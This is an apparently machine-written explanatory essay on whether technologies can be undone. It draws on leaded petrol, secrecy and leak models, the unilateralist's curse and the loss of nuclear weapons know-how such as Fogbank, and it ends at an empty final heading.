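# Whether technological developments can be reversed

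## What it means to say that a technology cannot be reversed

In debates about technology, irreversibility is the claim that nobody can undo a development. People make this claim most often about nuclear weapons, and lately about artificial intelligence, usually as a reason for not trying to stop something. They may mean that a method has spread beyond those who could keep it secret, so nobody can contain it again. Or they may mean that a government, a firm or a whole society has started on a course that it can no longer change.

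A disclosure is the spread of knowledge, or of a file that anyone can copy, beyond the people who could have kept it secret. A commitment is a course of action already under way, such as building, selling, using or depending on a technology. To reverse a disclosure, the original holders would have to regain control of the knowledge or of every copy of the file. People can reverse a commitment by stopping or undoing the activity, whether or not the knowledge behind it survives. If a chemical firm's process has leaked to a rival, the firm can close its own plant, but the rival will still have the process. A commitment can be very hard to reverse even when nothing about it is secret, as when a city has built its suburbs around the car.

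### What the common sayings mean

People who say that the genie cannot be put back in its bottle usually mean that knowledge, once disclosed, cannot be unlearned. The Japan Times' *defense of the nonnuclear option* (2006) used the phrase this way about the knowledge that produced the atomic bomb, but it denied that the world must therefore accept the weapons and asked governments to reduce and eventually eliminate them. Others apply the phrase to the use of a technology. Greenhalgh, in *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, describes people who use it to mean that generative AI (software that produces text and images) is now part of life and that the responsible thing is to learn to use it well.

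When people say "the toothpaste is out of the tube" about a leaked document or a published recipe, they are talking about knowledge, as they are when they say "the genie is out of the bottle." When they say it about an oil spill, they are talking about matter, and the phrase describes how much effort reversal would take, since most of the toothpaste could be put back with enough patience.

The "point of no return" is an aviation term for the place on a flight beyond which an aircraft lacks the fuel to get back to where it took off. In arguments about technology, it means the moment after which no available action can prevent a given outcome. Like "the die is cast", which Julius Caesar supposedly said as he led his army over the Rubicon in 49 BC, it describes a commitment. But people often apply it to invention, which discloses how to make something. In an essay on nuclear weapons that Common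 Dreams published after the release of the film *Oppenheimer*, David Barash and Ward Wilson write that pessimists treat the moment of invention as a line that nobody can cross back over. Using the phrase this way makes the later decisions to build the technology, and to go on building it, look as though they have already been made.

### Five layers of a technology

Most technologies survive in some respects and disappear in others, so the two claims are too coarse to describe them. Separating a technology into five layers helps, because people can undo one layer without undoing the others.

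| Layer | What it consists of | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The principle or recipe, in books, patents and memories | Everyone forgetting it and every record disappearing |
| Practical skill | The ability of particular people and workshops to make the thing work | Practitioners leaving without successors |
| Objects and copies | Devices, stocks, factories, files | Destroying them, collecting them or using them up |
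| Use and institutions | Habits, markets, laws and jobs that depend on the technology | Users switching and rules changing |
| Effects | What the technology has already done to bodies and places | Repairing the damage, or waiting for it to fade |

Disclosure involves a technology's ideas and, if the technology is a file, its copies. Commitments lie mostly in its use and institutions, and in the factories that serve them. Skill falls between disclosure and commitment because part of it is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and documents cannot fully convey. The Independent made this point about nuclear weapons, whose design requires more than textbook physics. Effects are separate from both disclosure and commitment, and can outlast them.

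A change may be called "irreversible" for any of four reasons. It may be that no action by anyone could restore the earlier state, that restoring it would cost more than anyone will pay, that it will return too slowly to help people now alive, or that no single actor can restore it although many acting together could. People say "impossible" in all four cases. However, money can cover a high cost, and an agreement can enable many actors to do what one cannot, but neither can restore a state that no action could bring back.

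### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a useful example because its five layers have had very different fates. The additive was tetraethyl lead, a liquid that the German chemist Carl Löwig first made in 1853. In 1921 chemists working for General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a small amount of it to petrol improved engine performance, as Chemistry World recounts, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. The idea is as available now as it was then. Anyone can look up the compound's formula and properties in a reference work, and no government that banned the fuel tried to prevent this.

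The skill of making tetraethyl lead also survives, though few people have it. In its *Form 10-K* for 2024, an annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the chemicals company Innospec says it believes it is still the world's only producer of tetraethyl lead for aviation gasoline. The company could be wrong about its competitors, and its claim covers only that market, but production clearly continues.

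The leaded petrol itself disappeared because people burned it. The UNEP notice announcing its end gives the date as July 2021, when Algeria used up its last stocks. Fuel runs out through use because each litre can be burned only once, but using computer files would not deplete them.

Ending the use of leaded petrol took much longer. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), counts 117 countries still using it in 2002, when UNEP and its partners began a campaign against it. They gave technical advice, invested in refinery upgrades, and met resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006, and Algeria was the last country to switch, in 2021. UNEP is describing its own success here, and other causes contributed. *Environmental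 lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) points to the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases and required fuel without tetraethyl lead. UNEP's statement that most high-income countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s also looks too early. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* (Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sweden's petrol became lead-free in 1995 and that leaded petrol emissions in Australia ended in 2002. Britain's ban came in 1999.

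The worldwide end of leaded fuel applies only to road vehicles, and small piston-engined aircraft still burn it. In October 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency determined that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Because some aircraft have no approved substitute, Congress nevertheless required in 2024 that airports that had offered leaded aviation fuel in 2022 or earlier continue to offer it until the end of 2030, or until a replacement arrives if that is sooner. In a transition plan published on 30 July, the US aviation regulator, FAA (2026), committed to enforcing this requirement to maintain supplies during the changeover, while it tests three unleaded fuels.

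### What the lead left behind

Chen and colleagues estimate that leaded petrol had put more than nine million tonnes of lead into the environment by the time the last ban took effect. How much of the effect has reversed depends on where the lead went. In the surface water of the North Atlantic, downwind of the United States, dissolved lead has fallen from over 150 picomoles per kilogram in the 1970s to between 20 and 40. In the air of the world's major cities, it has fallen from more than 1,000 nanograms per cubic metre to as little as 10 to 50. Soil has kept far more of its lead. Chen and colleagues expect it to remain there for centuries, and wind and traffic lift it back into the air as dust. Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite ‘90s ban* attributes up to 40% of the lead in the city's airborne particles to petrol burned more than twenty years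 ago.

Ending the use of leaded petrol protected children born later but could not restore what older people had already lost. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) combines national blood surveys with population counts to estimate that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had, as small children, more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the threshold for clinical concern in 2015. It puts the loss at about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. This total depends heavily on blood lead levels inferred from petrol consumption for the years before 1976, when the surveys began. The later fall in exposure does not depend on that inference. About 99% of children born between 1976 and 1980 were above the threshold, compared with 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015.

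That loss is irreversible in the strict sense. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* describes lead as a poison that builds up in the skeleton and does irreversible, untreatable damage. Contaminated soil can be cleaned, but at a cost. *Urban Airborne Lead*, a study of air filters from El Paso, Texas, traced most of the lead in the air to contaminated local soil and concluded that the difficulty and expense of large-scale clean-up may limit how far airborne lead can fall in practice in many cities. Smaller clean-ups are affordable. Mielke and colleagues cite Norway's national plan to map and clean the soil at childcare centres and playgrounds, and they report that covering contaminated soil with clean soil works.

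The other option is to wait, but estimates of how long that would take vary widely. *A Temporal Association between Accumulated Petrol (Gasoline) Lead Emissions and Motor Neuron Disease in Australia* gives petrol lead in soil an expected half-life of about 700 years. In New Orleans, however, Mielke and colleagues report that median soil lead fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram in about fifteen years, and median blood lead from 3.6 to 1.2 micrograms per decilitre in about twelve. These figures may not measure the same thing, because the Australian one is based on the assumption that lead stays in place until geological processes bury or remove it, whereas lead missing from a New Orleans sample may only have blown elsewhere. Even at the faster rate, a city's soil would stay contaminated for decades.

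Lead also travels long distances in the air, so a country that bans the fuel and cleans its own soil still receives some of its neighbours' emissions. No single government could have ended the exposure, though governments together ended its main source. An American airport manager who wants to stop selling leaded fuel is similarly constrained, because the decision belongs to Congress and the regulators.

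### From knowledge to activity, and back

Once these layers are separated, the common argument that an activity cannot be stopped because the knowledge behind it cannot be taken back looks weaker. General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command quoted by Common Dreams, said that one cannot "un-invent nuclear weapons", and people often take remarks like this as proof that the weapons cannot be eliminated. In History News Network's *Can the Nuclear Genie Be Put Back In the Bottle?*, another version of their essay, Barash and Wilson reject the reasoning that the weapons will exist for as long as the knowledge of how to build them does. Wilson, speaking for the Carnegie Council, fully accepts that the knowledge cannot be taken back but calls this "absolutely irrelevant".

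His reason is that people keep technologies differently from knowledge. A recipe can sit in a library for centuries at almost no cost, but a weapon or a refinery disappears when people stop paying for it, staffing it and repairing it, even if the knowledge of how to build it survives. Barash and Wilson write that "Crappy ideas don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned." They mention the penny-farthing bicycle and the Stanley Steamer, a steam-powered car that sold more than ten thousand units between 1897 and 1927. Their best case is the hand mortar of the 1600s, a short gun for firing grenades. The soldier lit the grenade's fuse, pushed it down the barrel, picked the gun up, aimed and fired. The grenade might explode in the barrel, land among his own troops, or lose its fuse and fail to explode. Armies stopped using hand mortars even though they knew how to make them and nobody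 had outlawed them.

These examples refute the inference, since a single technology that people remember but no longer use is enough to do so. They are much weaker evidence that nuclear weapons will also fall out of use. Most of them worked badly or were replaced by something better, and an army that gave up the hand mortar had little to fear from a neighbour that kept it. The comparison holds only if nuclear weapons have never been very useful, which anyone who believes in deterrence will deny and which the essay asserts more than it argues. Barash and Wilson concede that their argument is not in itself a case against the weapons. Leaded petrol is a harder test of the same point, because it worked, people were still making money from it, and governments had to ban it. However, they had unleaded fuel to replace it.

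To conclude that a technology cannot be reversed because knowledge of it has spread, one must also assume that someone with that knowledge will always have the motive and means to use it, and that nobody else will be able to stop them. This may be true of some technologies, but it depends on incentives and power, so the spread of knowledge alone does not establish it.

Stopping an activity does not by itself remove the ability to resume it. Leaded petrol for cars has gone, yet the formula is public and at least one company still makes the additive. A government that repealed its ban would hardly be hindered by a lack of knowledge. The obstacles would be its cars' catalytic converters and the absence of demand. Governments therefore have to keep the ban in force. For the same reason, the Japan Times paired its call for nuclear disarmament with one for more vigilance against the spread of the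 weapons. How quickly anyone could start again depends on how much skill and equipment remain. The London Review of Books' *wasting assets* goes further than Wilson and argues that even nuclear weapons can, in a meaningful sense, be disinvented. However, a country that had lost the practical skill but kept the textbooks would still begin well ahead of the people who first had to find out whether a bomb was possible.

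## Why disclosed knowledge cannot be recalled, and what secrecy achieves

Textbooks outlast weapons and workshops because knowledge is very easy to copy and no copy depends on the original. Once an engineer tells a colleague how a process works, the colleague can tell others without asking her. If the engineer later regrets having spoken, burns her notes or dies, the others still know, and soon nobody may be able to identify them all. Similarly, anyone who has downloaded a blueprint or the weights of an AI model still has a copy after the publisher takes the original down.

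Since nobody can undo a disclosure, anyone who wants to control knowledge has to prevent the disclosure or postpone it.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that n people hold a secret and that each has a probability p of leaking it in any given year, whatever the others do. The probability that nobody has leaked it after t years is (1 − p)^(nt). If p is 1%, ten people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year, but a hundred people have only a 37% chance. Ten people also have a 37% chance of keeping it for ten years, because the probability depends only on p and the total number of person-years.

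The 1% is only an illustration, and real leak rates may be far lower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated them from three secrets that eventually came out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He put each person's chance of leaking in a given year at between about 4 and 250 in a million. At the lowest rate, a hundred people would have a 98% chance of keeping a secret for fifty years, and at the highest, a 29% chance. Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting whole workforces as holders of the secret, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. But he could only use secrets that had come out, which pushes the estimates up. His formula also differs slightly from the one above, and gives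 a hundred people at 1% a 53% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

Both formulas treat leaks as independent, which they rarely are. If a hundred people keep their secret on one server, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks into it, the secret has a 99% chance of lasting the year, even though each holder's risk is the same as before. Leak rates also change when a war starts or when staff come to believe their employer is doing wrong, and some people are much less discreet than others. The formulas are therefore more useful for explaining why organisations limit how many people know something than for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

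In any version of the model, the chance that a secret has already been disclosed never falls. Grimes first wrote that it could decline as the people who knew the secret died, but he withdrew the equation behind that claim in Grimes (2016), *Correction*. Their deaths slow the increase but cannot undo a disclosure.

### When the most optimistic person decides

People sometimes disclose information because they think it will do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think it too dangerous to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

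The researchers in this example all want what is best for everyone and differ only in how they judge the risk. Any one of them can publish, and publication cannot be undone, so the person with the most favourable view of it decides for the whole group. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If publication would be harmful, and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that someone publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people and a 10% chance of error each, that probability is 41%.

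The paper derives p from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate is the true value of the release plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so that release does moderate harm, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

One remedy is for the group to share its evidence and vote. Another, which needs no communication, is for anyone inclined to publish to reason that, if everyone else has held back, she has probably overestimated the benefits, and to demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of two should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only on estimates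 above 1. Either remedy fails if one member of the group ignores it.

Critics have questioned how far the curse reaches. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that it affects all agents, whatever they know about their own fallibility. The objection is correct within the model, and the original paper makes the same point about ideally rational agents, but it adds that real people can seldom do the necessary calculations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of US decision-making in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, and many people are glad he did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved the historical record. They suggest that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than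 harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons.

This objection concerns how often disclosure is a mistake, which the model does not cover. The two kinds of mistake still differ. A group that wrongly withholds a result can publish it the following year, although the delay may have done some harm, but it cannot withdraw what readers have learned from a result it wrongly published.

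### How knowledge spreads without a leak

A secret can also lose its value even if every holder keeps quiet, because others may work it out for themselves. They are more likely to try if they know that someone has already succeeded. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It distinguishes data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from ideas, such as using fission to make a bomb. The idea may be enough for a well-prepared developer, and sometimes showing that something is possible helps others to repeat it.

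Demonstrating a technology proves that it can be built. Before anyone has built a device, a government considering a large project must allow for the chance that it is impossible and the money will be wasted. Afterwards, the government only has to judge whether its own people can do the same. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago warned the US government that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the weapon was first demonstrated. The bombing of Hiroshima two months later showed every government that the bomb worked. Secrecy could still protect the design, but no country could use the bomb in war without revealing that it existed.

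The US government later tested how well protected the design itself was. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California began in 1964, when four countries had nuclear weapons. The laboratory asked three physicists with recent doctorates to design a bomb, choosing them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They could use only unclassified material, and they began in a university library. They found a good deal in publications from Atoms for Peace, the US programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to weapons designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.

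They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. At first no one told them whether it would work, and the Pentagon arranged a lecture tour for them at government agencies and research institutions. When the tour ended, a weapons designer told them that their bomb, if built, would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment shows that competent outsiders can produce their own design even when an existing one is guarded. It does not show that they could have built a bomb, because nobody made the device. The team did not have to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which Nautilus identifies as the real obstacle, and did not need the manual skill that documents leave out. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that Iranian engineers had plenty of information about uranium centrifuges but lost many of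 the machines before discovering that the technicians assembling them should have worn gloves.

The three physicists also had help that a small country might lack, since experienced designers answered their questions about tests. One of them said later that their big advantage over the Manhattan Project was that "we knew it could work." Their success is therefore evidence about rediscovering something already known to be possible, which is probably easier than discovering it for the first time. Better evidence about first discovery comes from 1939, when French and American teams found within weeks of each other that splitting uranium releases neutrons. People also cite coincidences of this kind when they call inventions inevitable.

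The team's four-page bibliography is still classified, even though everything in it came from open sources. It would save a beginner the work of finding the few documents that matter among the many that do not. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that pointing to information that is already public increases a danger. Even after facts become public, governments can sometimes use secrecy to keep them harder to find.

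### The Progressive case

In 1979, the US government went to court to try to protect a secret of this kind. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors believed that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department replied that the Atomic Energy Act forbade disclosing the information in some passages, and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

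In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction later that month. He forbade the magazine, its editors and Morland to disclose the restricted technical material, but left them free to publish the rest of the article and to criticise government secrecy. As far as he knew, no US court had stopped a publication in this way before.

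The defendants argued that the information was already public and that any diligent person could find it. Warren accepted that some of it was public, but found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He also thought that selecting and combining scattered facts took expertise. As an example of what an expert could learn from public material, he mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

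Warren allowed that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb even if he granted an injunction. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many capable scientists, but he worried that a medium-sized country could move faster if it learned which approaches to avoid. He also reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, but a mistaken decision to allow publication could not be if it contributed to a nuclear war.

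The injunction bound only the parties to the case. In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue, six months later than planned.

The court delayed one publication and could have punished anyone who defied its order, but it could not stop Hansen from independently doing what Morland had done, or make readers forget Hansen's letter once it was in print. Keeping the order against the magazine in place would have kept very little secret. Bostrom and colleagues treat the publication as an example of the unilateralist's curse, but say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether it did more harm than good.

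Trade-secret law, which protects businesses' confidential recipes and methods, has the same limit. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only while it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. If an employee takes a formula to a competitor, a court can order the competitor to stop using it and to pay damages. If the formula becomes public, it is no longer a trade secret, and the owner cannot stop the public at large from using it. Courts do not try to make it secret again, but they can make the person who broke the confidence pay, and can bar that person from using the formula for as long as the improper head start would have lasted. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court also said that trade-secret law gives no protection against a competitor who invents the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product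 apart.

### What secrecy achieves

A secret that will eventually come out may still be worth keeping. Secrecy delays rivals, leads them to spend money on approaches that the secret's holders already know to be poor, and stops some who might have succeeded with help from ever succeeding. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 and 1940 is a good test of these benefits because it failed at first and then partly succeeded.

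According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had feared a nuclear explosive since the mid-1930s. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw that the splitting might release neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a telegram proposing secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

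By then the Columbia group had made the same discovery and, after much argument, had asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard and his friends now proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of submission would establish who had been first, but that the journals postpone printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with it despite doubting that it would work.

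Joliot refused because he and his colleagues believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such an agreement, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. A news release had also misled them into thinking that Americans had already announced the main result. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released, and the Columbia papers appeared too. Physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possibilities, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart concludes that the French publication set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

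One team defeated a plan that nearly everyone else supported, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Joliot's team published partly because they were optimistic about the consequences, thinking that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. But they were also competing for priority, and in the model nobody gains personally from publishing first.

The second attempt went better. When war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, so Szilard mainly had to persuade Americans. In 1940 he withheld a long paper of his own on nuclear reactors and persuaded others to hold back theirs. Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but the head of his group eventually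 told him to do so. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing result without seeing its connection to weapons. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a committee to review fission papers before publication. Within weeks, American physicists were censoring all their work on fission, without any government involvement.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. Later in 1940, German scientists made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Fermi's figure, which secrecy kept from them, might have shown them their mistake. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because German scientists might have distrusted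 the American figure, and a working reactor would still have left them far from a bomb.

Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Bostrom argues more generally that someone who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Soviet spies also obtained American designs during the war, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

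The American physicists kept their right to publish. Breit had told journal editors from the start that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists discussed when to release the papers.

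## How practical know-how is lost and what it takes to recover it

If nobody uses a practical skill for long enough, and its last practitioners retire without training anyone, it can disappear even when every document about it survives. By contrast, the fission papers that American physicists withheld in 1940 lost no information while they were unpublished.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if governments stopped designing nuclear weapons and nobody trained new designers for about two generations, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented. They thought a later government might still be able to build one, but that even with the old documents it would have to reinvent much of the work and could not simply copy it.

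### What weapon designers know

The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and send. MacKenzie (1996) illustrates tacit knowledge with the bicycle in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article almost unchanged. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they do it, and they teach children by showing them and letting them make mistakes. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make Palaeolithic-style stone tools, long after the skill died out, but they cannot be sure whether they have recovered the old skill or invented a different one.

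The early history of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, suggests that explicit knowledge is not enough to build them, although people who say they cannot be uninvented usually assume it is. When the laboratory's first recruits arrived in 1943, they heard lectures that already contained the basic idea of the weapon. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the design would be easy once someone had produced the nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

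MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that the programs only approximated what happens in an explosion and that they used judgement to decide when to trust the results. They considered a prediction fairly good if the actual explosive power was within 25% of it. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The factories that made the weapons also depended on tacit knowledge, because the written specifications never covered everything and workers learned to fill the gaps.

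These witnesses had a motive to exaggerate. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear testing, and many designers opposed it, arguing that only tests kept their judgement sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had spent their careers on compact, sophisticated warheads, whose performance is sensitive to small changes. A larger and simpler weapon is less sensitive, and their testimony does not establish how much judgement designing one would take.

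### The difficulty of copying a bomb

Full descriptions of a working nuclear bomb have not been enough for other countries to copy it quickly. Soviet spies obtained designs that included a detailed description by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, but Soviet scientists still took slightly longer than the original project had. The head of their design team said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more knowledge to draw on, because about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped write a working manual from memory. The British meant to copy the American bomb but ended up changing the design, and took five years. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials later said that China had given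 Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan took several years to turn into a weapon.

As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, these figures cannot show how long design alone takes, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The first tests of all the later national programmes seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if essential knowledge could not be passed on in writing. The early failures came at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose staff could consult the Los Alamos documents. Its first test, in 1953, was so weak that it left the supporting tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failure is weak evidence about how hard copying is. Moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries known to have followed the United States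 did it faster.

The record suggests that a full description of a bomb saves its recipient much less work than one would expect. Buying equipment also helps less than expected. From the mid-1970s, Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought computer programs and specialised machines from Western companies. When inspectors examined its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found several primitive designs but no settled, practical one. One assessment identified the lack of skilled people as the programme's critical weakness, although an Israeli air raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

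### Why a second attempt would be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to take their own argument too far. First, later builders would know that the task was possible, as every government did after Hiroshima, and they would also know which approaches had worked. Britain's first test, in 1952, gave similar encouragement to France, where many people had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. Second, relevant skills would survive outside the weapons programmes, especially in the nuclear power industry. Third, every well-documented programme was building towards a sophisticated arsenal, so a government or group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less know-how, though nobody is known to have tried this. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building a crude weapon would be easy, but he later put his name to an analysis that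 gave more emphasis to the skills required.

Weapons laboratories can also preserve what their staff know. After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, it began to collect the records of its weapons programme in an archive, which the Los Angeles Times (1995) expected to fill a major library. Don McCoy, a manager at Los Alamos, told the newspaper that without the archive the country would be hard-pressed to start producing the weapons again. But an archive can hold only what someone has recorded, so the laboratories also needed to train people. Gusterson (2005) describes older designers teaching a new generation through simulated tests, in which they reinterpreted data from the 1950s and 1960s and worried about the effect of using a new glue in an ageing weapon.

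Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke see this effort as a repair of the whole system of people, machines and institutions that produces knowledge about weapons. According to the summary of their work in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023), the laboratories kept their expertise from eroding by using modelling and simulation instead of explosions to produce it. If this is right, MacKenzie and Spinardi were too quick to assume that designers either pass on tacit knowledge intact or lose it. Designers can also develop new skills through new practice, and these may be good enough for the purpose.

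It is hard to tell whether weapon designers' know-how is good enough without a nuclear test. Veterans of an earlier suspension of US testing, from 1958 to 1961, told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people had come to trust their calculations more as the older designers left. When testing resumed, one underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. Today's computer programs and experiments are far better, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that senior managers at both design laboratories still say the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rests on expert judgement.

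The preservation effort weakens the prediction that a nuclear-armed state might lose its skills by accident, at least while it keeps paying to maintain them. It has little bearing on a country that has decided to stop. The central claim still holds for such a country. Documents alone would not be enough, and the longer people went without practice, the more they would have to relearn. But the claim that the second attempt would be as hard as the first, which MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves qualified, does not hold up.

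### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American and British submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American warheads, needed more Fogbank when it set out to refurbish the W76. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, investigated the programme in 2009. According to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, the NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left.

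The staff built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material they first made was not good enough. Los Alamos's magazine, the *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had not recorded it and could not have told their successors about it after they retired. They had only repeated a method that happened to work, and that practice ended when production stopped.

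The trouble with Fogbank delayed the refurbished warheads by more than a year and caused a cost overrun of $69 million, according to a GAO passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center, which disputed the view that the United States was losing its technical expertise, took the report as evidence of bad management. GAO did blame the managers, who had known that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks and had not dealt with it adequately. But bad management and lost expertise are compatible explanations, because better managers would have started earlier, and they needed to start early because the knowledge had been lost.

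The NNSA did learn to make Fogbank again. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said it had drawn on laboratories across the weapons programme and on private companies, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. This is the agency's own assessment of a secret product. Still, about twenty years after production ended, a wealthy government restored a lost process for a sum that was small by the standards of a weapons programme. Its advantages included working laboratories and old warheads containing the material. A country that had dismantled everything would have neither, and would face many such problems at once.

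### Disarmament and the ability to rebuild

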